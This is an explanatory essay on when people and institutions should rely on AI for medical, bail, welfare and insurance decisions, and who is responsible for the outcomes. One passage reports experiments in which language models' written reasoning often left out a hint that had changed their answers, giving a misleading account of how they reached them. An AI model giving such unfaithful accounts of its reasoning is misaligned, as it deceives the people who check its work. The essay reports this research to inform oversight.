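| The AI, except for rare patients | 840 | 80 | 920 |

The doctor should usually defer to the AI, except for patients in the rare group, so she needs to be able to identify them. Suppose she follows a hunch that picks out half of the rare patients and a tenth of the ordinary ones. She then decides 140 cases herself, making ten more correct decisions than the AI would have among the 50 rare patients and 12 fewer among the 90 ordinary ones. The total is 898 correct decisions, two fewer than if she had always deferred. Her exceptions help only if more than 40% of the patients she makes them for are in the rare group, four times the group's share of all patients.

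She also cannot identify the rare group just by noticing that she disagrees with the AI. If her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated within each group, they disagree on about 44% of rare patients and 24% of ordinary ones. But ordinary patients are so much more common that they account for five out of six disagreements.

This is awkward for reliabilism, because the process that produced a rare patient's result can be described either as "the AI", which is right 90% of the time, or as "the AI applied to someone with unusual anatomy", which is right 60% of the time. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A doctor who has no way of knowing that the AI is less accurate for these patients can reasonably believe its answer. A hospital that could have checked its accuracy for them has less excuse for relying on it.

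A hospital can check an AI without following its reasoning by measuring its accuracy separately for each group of patients it is worried about, but the results are imprecise for small groups. With 100 patients from such a group, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, and with 20 patients the margin is about 21 points. The hospital also has to identify the group before it can run the check. A model whose reasoning doctors can follow can help with that, because a doctor may notice that it ignores something important about her patient.

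### New conditions and missing outcomes

A record of past accuracy may stop applying when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to serve a different population. All its patients might then be like the rare tenth, without anyone noticing. Staff can keep comparing the AI's answers with what happens to patients, but some outcomes take years to appear. The rate at which doctors disagree with the AI gives a faster warning. If a doctor used to disagree in 26% of cases and now disagrees in 40%, something has probably changed, but it could be the AI, the patients or the doctor.

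For some decisions, nobody ever learns whether they were right. Courts do not find out how jailed defendants would have behaved, and an asylum official may never learn whether an applicant told the truth. If an AI trained on past asylum decisions matched officials' verdicts 95% of the time, that would show that it agreed with the officials, including in cases where they were wrong. Reliabilism can't justify relying on such a system, because the system has no record of being right. The case for demanding reasons is strongest here. If the AI's stated reason for doubting an applicant is that two interviews contradict each other, an official can at least check the transcripts.

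### Reasons from a language model

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, tested whether the reasons a language model gives reflect what produced its answer. They asked models that write out their reasoning before answering a set of multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that left out the hint.

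Written reasoning can reveal more on harder tasks. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing when a task was too difficult to solve without writing out the steps. If that is right, the written steps of a complicated dose calculation probably reveal more than a paragraph supporting a quick judgment about whether a witness is credible. Companies have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the percentages may be out of date.

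A stated reason can be useful even if it had no influence on the model's answer. If a model writes that two drugs interact, a pharmacist can look up the interaction, and the danger is the same whatever led the model to mention it. But a stated reason helps in this way only if the reader checks it. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed correct advice just as readily when the reasoning given for it contained mistakes.

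Even a careful reader cannot find an influence that the memo leaves out, such as a defendant's name. A court can test for one by changing the name, keeping everything else the same and running the model again many times. This test works on any black box, but it is much harder to do with a judge, who would remember the case.

### Deferring on moral questions

Even when a prediction is completely reliable, the doctor still has to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an AI that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, to be safe. Another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the AI, but they disagree about which risk is worse. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable AI can justify a belief without justifying an action. In *We might be afraid of black-box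 algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear these algorithms, starting with this gap between belief and action.

The two doctors could ask an AI which risk is worse, but it would be hard to establish that its moral judgments were reliable. Doctors can check a forecast of infection against what happens to the baby, but they can't check in the same way a judgment about how many babies to expose to side effects to prevent one infection. A hospital could count how often the AI agrees with its ethics committee, though as with the asylum officials, that wouldn't show whether the AI's judgments were correct.

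The philosopher Alison Hills has a different objection to moral deference, which would apply even to a perfectly reliable adviser. Someone who takes a moral view on trust may do the right thing without understanding why it is right. Few people would mind if a doctor relied on a laboratory for a potassium level, but it would be more troubling if her only reason for withholding antibiotics from a baby were that the software had recommended it.

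Still, people sometimes have good reason to defer on moral questions, as when a judge leaves a relative's case to a colleague because she doubts her own fairness. Moral advice also doesn't always require deference. An AI might point out that the doctor gave antibiotics last week to a baby at lower risk. The AI's opacity hardly matters here, because she can check whether the claim is true and whether the two cases differ, and if she changes her mind, it will be for a reason she understands.

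Being unable to follow an AI's reasoning matters more when a moral judgment looks like a factual one. Durán and Jongsma discuss the worry that software will rank treatments by how long patients can expect to live, although some patients care more about avoiding suffering. A doctor who just recommends the first treatment on the list has deferred to the software's designers about what her patient should value. Durán and Jongsma suggest that the software should offer several suitable treatments, and that the doctor or the software should set out the risks and side effects of each so that the patient can choose.

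## Would a more accurate AI be entitled to decide?

If an AI predicted better than any available person for every group it assessed, and its users could follow its reasoning, most reasons for distrusting its advice would disappear. People would still have to choose what the AI should predict and how much risk justifies acting on a prediction. Several philosophers and lawyers also argue that some decisions should stay with people even if people make them less accurately.

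### How bad is each mistake?

A court that jails people for what they might do can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is detaining someone who would have attended court and committed no crime. A false negative is releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Let p be the probability that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released, and let c_FP and c_FN be how bad a false positive and a false negative are, all things considered.

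If the court detains the defendant, there is a chance of 1 − p that it has made a false positive, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it releases the defendant, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Detention is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN). Dividing by the sum of the two costs then gives the decision threshold:

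detain if p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If wrongful detention is three times as bad as wrongful release, the threshold for detention is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. If they are equally bad, it is 50%. A defendant with a 60% risk would therefore be released under the first weighting and detained under the second. Two courts could accept the same AI's estimate of 60% and still disagree about whether to detain this defendant, and a more accurate AI would not help them settle which weighting is right.

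The rule can also be used to work out a ratio from a threshold. A court that detains everyone with a risk above 20% is acting as if a wrongful release were four times as bad as a wrongful detention, even if nobody there has thought about the ratio. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applied to bail, his ratio gives a threshold of 91%, which few defendants would reach. Blackstone was writing about punishment for past crimes, though, and a court might reasonably use a lower ratio for a few weeks in jail.

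The formula assumes that detention always prevents the harm and that jailing a person who would have offended has no downside. It also uses the same c_FP for every defendant, although a few weeks in jail will make some people lose a job or custody of a child and will affect others much less. Two defendants with the same risk could therefore deserve different thresholds. A court could adjust for this, but someone would have to find out about each defendant's circumstances and decide how much weight to give them.

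Even when people agree on a threshold, there is still a problem with who bears the mistakes. In this invented example, the AI's probabilities are exactly right for both groups, and the court detains everyone whose probability is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk (detained) | 50 | 20 |
| People with a 20% risk (released) | 50 | 80 |
| People who would cause no trouble if released | 60 | 72 |
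| Number of those whom the court detains | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

A harmless member of group A is three times as likely to go to jail as a harmless member of group B. The court could even out those rates by using a separate threshold for each group, but it would then jail some people in group B while releasing people in group A who pose the same risk. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that studies of bail tools have shown that this conflict is unavoidable for the most common measures of false positives. He treats it as a question of equity that neither greater accuracy nor a return to human judges will answer, since judges' mistakes can fall just as unevenly.

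### Predicting the wrong thing

An AI is accurate only about the outcome it predicts, which is often a stand-in for something harder to measure. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, lists such substitutions: need becomes a predicted cost, merit becomes a score, and risk becomes a probability. Whoever makes the substitution settles much of the decision before an official sees the first case.

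In 2019, the health researcher Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm American hospitals used to pick out patients who needed extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients. Its designers had trained it to predict what each patient would cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so at any given score the Black patients were sicker. An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would have had the same fault. The remedy was to predict illness instead, but a person had to recognize that cost was the wrong target.

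Sometimes there is no good target. Huq mentions tools for evaluating teachers, which critics attack because nobody has a well-defined measure of what a teacher contributes. He concludes that if no measure tracks job performance, employers should stop evaluating those employees by machine. Critics of criminal risk scores similarly argue that there is no sound measure of a person's propensity for violence.

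### Attention to the individual case

People could choose the target and the threshold once, in public, and then let the AI apply them to everyone. Anyone who wants a human decision in each case has to explain why this arrangement would not be enough.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can provide individual justice, which he defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. A machine-learning system generalises from previous cases by design, so greater accuracy would not enable it to provide individual justice. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts algorithmic knowledge, which comes from patterns in a population, with the law's tradition of carefully evaluating the person in front of the court.

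Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions rely on facts that are easy to count, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. A formula might count a woman's missed court dates but not the hospital stay that explains them. This objection is stronger against older formulas than against language models, which can read a letter from the hospital. But Binns's point would still apply, because a model that has read the letter still treats her as one of many people with such letters.

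But judges generalise too. A judge who expects the woman to come back once she is well has learned from experience that people usually do. Huq observes that even good judgment often rests on generalisations, and that governments require seat belts and childhood vaccines based on population-wide evidence. If nobody can make a prediction without generalising, human judges can't provide individual justice in Binns's sense when they make predictions either. The idea of individual justice is more persuasive for the parts of a decision that aren't predictions, such as how much it matters that this mother would lose custody of this child.

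Findings about the past may also require a different kind of evidence from predictions. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith about a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can be 90% sure that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would probably have seen red if the screen had been red. A court assigning blame wants evidence like the friend's. If it convicted people because most people like them are guilty, a conviction would depend less on what the person had done, and the threat of punishment would deter less. That is a good reason to keep base rates from deciding criminal trials, but it has little bearing on bail, where everyone is guessing about the future.

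Individual attention can also harm people when officials give it unevenly. Until 2005, federal judges in the United States had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. The Supreme Court then made them advisory, and differences between judges grew sharply. One study he cites estimates that they doubled, so that a defendant could get an extra six months just for being assigned to a harsh judge. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. Huq concedes that a disparity alone doesn't prove that a system is unjust, since that depends on why we punish. Still, the defendant with the extra six months doesn't seem to have gained anything from the judge's discretion. Binns warns more generally that applying human judgment to some cases and not others can create inequities in individual justice.

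### Judges who could be defendants

Another defence of human judges rests on democratic equality rather than on how well they reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect machines to eventually catch the errors people now catch, and they look for an argument that would still hold then. They argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should be open to having the same decisions made about them, a condition they call role-reversibility. By this standard, they say, the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant and the neighbour a juror. An AI can't go to prison, so it fails the condition however good its verdicts are.

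In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect this to mercy. They argue that judges who can imagine themselves on trial are able to be merciful, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies most directly, in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when the judges are human, but sees it as a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. One such end could be to stop judges from imposing burdens that they would never have to bear. A human judge above the law would be tempted to do this, but it isn't obvious that an AI with nothing to gain from a harsh ruling needs the same restraint.

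Real judges are also less likely than jurors to end up in the defendant's position. A judge with savings will never sit in jail because she can't raise $500. And the legislators who set a bail threshold can themselves be arrested, so a rule that citizens make and a machine applies keeps some of the role-reversibility that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value. They could answer that voting on a rule is nothing like looking at a particular person and thinking "there but for the grace of God". That seems true of a jury trial that lasts a week, but it is harder to believe of a Utah judge who decides bail from a screen and never sees the defendant.

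Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it and it can't be the basis of a right. He adds that it has become rare even in criminal justice, and that officials can sometimes still show it after an algorithm has classified someone. Pardon boards already do roughly this with the sentences that judges impose. His first point is weakened by the possibility that a prisoner with no right to mercy might still have a right to ask for it from someone capable of giving it. But a pardon board would satisfy that right without a person making every original decision.

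### Being told why

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, defends a moral right to explanation in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), one that would hold whatever the law provides. People spend much of their lives under institutions with great power over them, such as employers, welfare offices and courts. To look after their own interests, they need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and to know afterwards how a decision was made so that they can contest mistakes. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy.

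*A Right to a Human Decision* takes a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows why it matters. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. If the housing office had told Taylor what the check had found, she could have pointed out the error herself.

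But Taylor needed an explanation, and it didn't have to come from a human decision-maker. A defendant can recalculate a PSA score by hand, while a jury convicts without giving reasons. The jury is therefore the best example for Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument but an awkward one for Vredenburgh's. Anyone who accepts both arguments needs to say which matters more.

Huq compares algorithms with human institutions, noting that trial judges overrule objections and the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals without explaining why. A defendant with no legal training may find the whole proceeding as baffling as an algorithm. Huq also argues that machine decisions rest on reasons that people supplied earlier, when they chose the data and the target. That is correct, but it would not have helped Taylor much, because knowing why the designers chose to search public records could not have shown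 her which record was wrong.

The hard case is an opaque AI that is much more accurate than any system people can understand. A strict right to an explanation would rule it out, and some people would suffer from mistakes it would have avoided. This conflict hardly arises in bail decisions, because formulas people can understand seem to be nearly as accurate as opaque systems.

### Expertise and authority

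Someone can know best and still have no right to give orders. A surgeon may know far better than the patient whether an operation is wise, but still needs the patient's consent to operate. The political philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". If this is a fallacy for people, it is also one for AI, and a more accurate AI would need some source of authority besides its accuracy, such as a law that gives its output legal effect.

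John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Ireland, doubts that a law would be enough. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that a legitimate public decision needs both a good result and a process that the people subject to it can understand and take part in. Algocracy, his word for government in which algorithms structure and constrain such decisions, might produce excellent results but leave no room for anyone to participate. Danaher considers both resisting and accommodating these systems, and he expects neither to succeed without giving up other things that people value.

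One answer to Danaher's worry is that people can take part by choosing the rule. Legislatures regularly change millions of lives without hearing from each person affected, and few people think this makes every statute illegitimate. A published threshold may even be more democratic than the discretion of a judge who never states one, because voters can argue about whether a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention. This answer works for a tool like the PSA if officials choose the threshold openly. It is weaker for a model so complex that the legislators who authorise it do not understand what they are voting for.

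Papadaki (2025), in *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law*, argues that the debate about AI and law has focused on due process, although legality in a democracy also raises questions of substantive justice. That point could support letting a more accurate AI decide, since a biased judge can hold a fair hearing and still reach an unjust result, but it could also support the opposite view, since an accurate prediction can serve a cruel policy.

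Some defenders of human decisions think that taking part in a decision about oneself is valuable in itself because it respects a person's dignity. Huq thinks this argument could equally favour machines. In a crowded welfare office, an applicant may have to let a powerful stranger air and rank her failings, and the stranger may simply dislike her. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot reportedly found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Huq also considers research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, in which people were more likely to obey the law if they felt that officials had heard them out. He notes that other researchers have challenged this evidence.

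Huq is more sympathetic to the worry that AI will add to existing imbalances of power. AI needs large amounts of data and computing, so governments and companies that are already powerful will gain most from it. It also reduces the time people must spend on each decision. A county that needs a judge's time for every detention can detain only a limited number of people, and an army that needs a person to approve every drone strike may carry out fewer of them. Huq accepts that these limits could justify keeping people in particular roles. He doubts that individuals separately claiming a right to a human decision could do much to correct an imbalance of power.

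### A right to a good machine decision

Huq concludes that there is no general right to a human decision. People design every AI and choose its data, so a right to human involvement would add nothing unless it required a person's judgment after the AI has classified a particular individual. His main objection to such a right is that the person who corrects the AI's mistakes will also make new ones. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that wealthy parents are the most likely to appeal against an algorithm's school grades. If their children's low grades were correct and human reviewers raised them anyway, there would be more errors than before.

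Suppose a welfare office's AI refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and all of them appeal. The reviewers reverse 60 of the 100 wrong refusals, but also 90 of the 900 correct ones. The number of mistakes rises from 100 to 130, so Huq is right if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But if wrongly refusing a poor applicant is twice as bad as wrongly paying someone, the weighted total falls from 200 to 170, and the appeals were worthwhile. Huq could reply that the office should lower its threshold for paying benefits, which would be cheaper than hearing appeals. That would help people who narrowly miss the threshold, but not someone like Taylor, whose record was wrong.

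Huq would rather repair the system than correct individual decisions when the record contains errors. If the data leave out something important, he thinks the office should fix the data for everyone, and he fears that correcting cases one by one will delay this. His alternative is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, calibration means that an event happens to 30% of the people given a 30% risk of it. Huq means something broader. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common standards of performance. Ideally, it would also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he admits that these conditions need more work. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese reads the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

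Huq's right would have protected people in Flint, Michigan, where the city was using a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting where to dig for defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city stopped using the tool and went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often. The residents had democratic reasons for objecting to the tool, but each wasted excavation used money and time that could have gone to a household with a defective pipe.

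The same is true in court. For every 1,000 people the mid-Atlantic judges released, about 24 more missed court or were arrested again than if the judges had followed their tool's ranking, and 24 others were jailed who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. Some of the first 24 will have hurt people, and police records identify those victims. No one can tell which detainees are the other 24, but anyone who defends leaving the decision to judges has to be able to justify it to them as well as to the victims.

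Huq's exceptions are wider than his conclusion suggests. He would not use machines for decisions with an ethical component, and he thinks this rules out much of what courts do. Yet he counts bail among the suitable uses because he treats it as a prediction. The threshold rule shows that bail also requires a judgment about harms. Officials can make that judgment once and leave the rest to the machine if the harms are much the same for everyone, but if they vary a great deal from one family to the next, a person still has to judge them in each case, however good the prediction is.

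### What the people affected prefer

Surveys and experiments mostly find that people want a human to decide. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Protesters against such algorithms have carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms". Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* refers to a "human-AI fairness gap" in how people see judges.

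Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, the lawyers who named the gap in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), also tested what would narrow it. Their participants read descriptions of legal proceedings and rated their fairness. They rated proceedings before AI judges as fairer when the litigant got a hearing and when people could interpret the AI's ruling. People therefore seem to prefer human judges partly because they want a hearing and reasons for the ruling, both of which an AI could in principle provide.

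This evidence has limits. Most participants in such studies are imagining a case and don't have their own liberty at stake. Other figures measure a different preference. In a 2018 survey by the consultancy Accenture, for example, a majority of patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but the virtual care may also have involved a human doctor. Preferences may also change with experience. Coglianese suggests that people could eventually demand decisions by AI, and a defendant whom the AI would release but the local judge would jail might already do so.

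Ji, like Coglianese, is less interested in who makes the final decision, and objects that research on human oversight focuses on the wrong person. That research focuses on whether the judge, doctor or caseworker exercises sound judgment with the AI's help. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person they are judging has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. Existing work on "recourse" partly addresses this by telling people what they would have to change to get a different result, such as how much debt to repay before a bank will lend. But it applies only after someone else has set the target they must meet. Ji also wants institutions to acknowledge and repair what people lose when an AI misdirects them.

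The paper makes a philosophical argument and doesn't test its proposals. It mainly concerns choices such as a career, where people are still working out what they want, whereas a defendant at a bail hearing already knows what she wants. The change of focus is still useful, because a judge's power to override a score doesn't help the defendant if she can't see the score, correct the record behind it or tell anyone about her child.

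## Who is responsible for a decision that a person and an AI made together?

A judge who follows a risk score is accountable for the result, because the law makes the decision hers. But she doesn't necessarily deserve blame if a defendant she releases hurts someone. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person for a harm, which are, loosely, control and knowledge. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) calls them the causal and epistemic conditions. The person's actions must have helped cause the harm, and she must have understood the situation well enough to see what could go wrong.

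Suppose scan-reading software and the radiologist who signs the report both miss a tumour. The company that designed the software, the hospital that bought it and the radiologist each had some knowledge and control, but each can also point to knowledge or control they lacked.

| | What they may not know | What they may not control |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | This hospital's scanners and patients | How staff use the software |
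| Buyer | Test results that the designer keeps secret | How the model works |
| User | How the software reached its answer | The alarm threshold and the time allowed for each scan |

These excuses aren't always good. A hospital that never asked for the test results and a radiologist who stopped looking at scans the AI had marked clear both chose their ignorance. Blame can also be shared, so the radiologist isn't absolved just because the hospital gave her too little time. Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone took reasonable care.

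### Harms with nobody to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would create responsibility gaps, meaning harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because nobody had enough knowledge or control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so the manufacturer cannot predict its behavior and the operator has not chosen it. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves a passenger stranded on a high floor. He thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility would sometimes fail.

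The PSA doesn't fit this description, since its weights are public and don't change between cases. Many medical image classifiers also stop learning before a hospital installs them. But a model that no longer changes can still surprise its designers, because nobody can predict how it will treat every unusual scan.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers aren't to blame if they warned the army that this could happen, because the army then accepted the risk. The commander didn't order the attack, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less her orders determine what it does. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for others to control but cannot take full responsibility.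 Since he believes a just war requires someone to answer for each death, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow may excuse the commander too easily. A drunk driver doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit, but we blame him because he knew he might hit someone. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it sometimes attacks people who surrender has taken a similar risk with their lives. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) and argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with the new machines.

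That still leaves harms that no careful person could have foreseen. We normally call those accidents, and nobody says that an unprecedented earthquake creates a responsibility gap. AI is different because someone chose to hand over a job that a person used to answer for. If a doctor alone had misread the scan, the patient could have asked her to explain herself.

Other philosophers think people can fill the responsibility gap by agreement. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer should accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The officer would then have a strong reason to refuse untested weapons. But volunteering for punishment doesn't make the officer guilty of what the weapon does.

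The law can often make a company pay for a harm without proof that anyone was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, applies this approach to software. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), courts may presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injuries and damaged property, so it will help a patient with a missed tumour more than a job applicant rejected by software. A separate directive on liability for AI would have made evidence easier to obtain, but the European Commission dropped the proposal in February 2025.

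John Danaher, who warned about algocracy, has also argued that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome. When two patients need the last ventilator, a doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years even if she chose well. Leaving the choice to a machine would spare her that guilt. Danaher's argument is plausible for a rare emergency, but the prospect of blame gives hospitals a reason to buy enough ventilators. Relief from blame can also affect other people's freedom. Kentucky's judges became more lenient toward defendants after a law recommended release, possibly because the legislature now shared the blame.

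### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Much of the public discussion was about pilot error.

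In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but repeatedly changed how it classified her. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during tests and had reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one. The employee in the car, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but so was Uber, which relied on one person to stay alert for hours in a car that seldom required her to intervene.

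Worrying about responsibility gaps can make crumple zones more likely, because an institution that must name a responsible person tends to name whoever is closest to the decision. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) lists accountability among the main arguments for human oversight, because an overseer can be held liable for a decision, unlike an AI, which has no legal personality. That is a good argument for giving someone real control, but an overseer who can only click "approve" is there largely to take the blame. Chiodo and colleagues add that this can keep a faulty system in use, since each failure looks like the overseer's fault.

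They also describe a trade-off. When a person and a machine work through a decision together, each exchange gives some insight into how they reached the result, but it becomes harder to say whose result it was. When the person can only accept or stop the machine's output, it is easier to tell who did what but harder to explain the machine's part.

### Who ends a nursing-home stay?

A dispute over American health insurance shows how hard it can be to say who made a decision. Many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits through private Medicare Advantage plans. After a hospital stay, these plans pay for time in a nursing home if the patient needs skilled care every day. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these nursing home stays for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay.

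Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool in 2023 for STAT, a health news outlet, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. By their account, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnoses and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The tool finds similar patients in a database of six million and predicts the patient's length of stay and discharge date. The coordinator follows the patient's progress and presses for more care or recommends that payment end. A physician employed by naviHealth makes the final decision.

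Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an algorithm that predicted a stay of 15 days. The insurer stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, while staff were still moving her with a hoist. Her first two appeals failed. She went home after nearly three months with a bill of almost $40,000, and a judge later ruled that the insurer should have covered all of it.

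The timing of one denial doesn't prove that the estimate caused it. Ross and Herman's stronger evidence is how naviHealth measured its staff. According to confidential documents, the company's 2022 target was to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm had projected, and its 2023 target was less than 1%. The company calculated this over a coordinator's whole caseload, so under the 2023 target, ten patients with 100 projected days between them could stay for a total of about 101. If one of them needed five extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of about four days early.

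A target like this might do harm if the estimates are wrong on average for a coordinator's patients. Ziad Obermeyer, who had exposed the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness, told STAT that this measure had a similar fault. Patients often leave nursing homes because they can't afford to stay or have poor insurance, so a tool trained on past stays predicts how long people like Millam stayed, which may be less than they needed.

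Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a naviHealth coordinator, said the company fired her in 2023 for late paperwork and for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She and two other former coordinators said the company refused most of their requests for more time. In 2021, employees had complained that physicians were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". This evidence comes from a few employees and from documents that STAT obtained, so it doesn't show how often physicians signed denials without reading the file.

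UnitedHealth gives a different account. It told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps patients and staff plan for future care. The company's roughly 2,000 coordinators may approve coverage but may not deny it. If they can't tell whether a stay is medically necessary, they refer it to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually.

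Much of this is compatible with STAT's account. A physician can sign every denial and still depend on coordinators to choose which cases to send and what to write about them. If the coordinators have a target, it can affect the result before the physician opens the file.

If the reporting is accurate, there is no responsibility gap here. The tool's designers knew how it worked but had never met Millam. The coordinators knew the patients best but could be fired for helping them. The physicians could refuse a denial, and those who didn't read the notes have a poor excuse for not knowing what was in them. The managers set the target and could have changed it, so they deserve a large share of the blame, although their names appear on none of the denials. Patients' families mostly saw the coordinator. Lynch recalls relatives screaming at her while she explained that someone else would make the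 final decision.

### The case in court

Families of patients who had lost coverage sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict to wrongfully end or refuse coverage. It also contains the widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate, based on how often denials are reversed on appeal. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases, so the true share of wrong denials could be much lower.

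In February 2025 the judge in the UnitedHealth lawsuit dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). Coverage documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their insurance claims, and the court will consider whether UnitedHealth kept that promise. The plaintiffs don't have to identify which manager, coordinator or physician was most to blame, because the company made the promise and would pay any damages.

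In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, including records from before it used the nH Predict algorithm, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The order cited a Senate investigation which found that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That comparison can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of new managers and targets, but the older records, which cover staff incentives and performance reviews, might make that possible.

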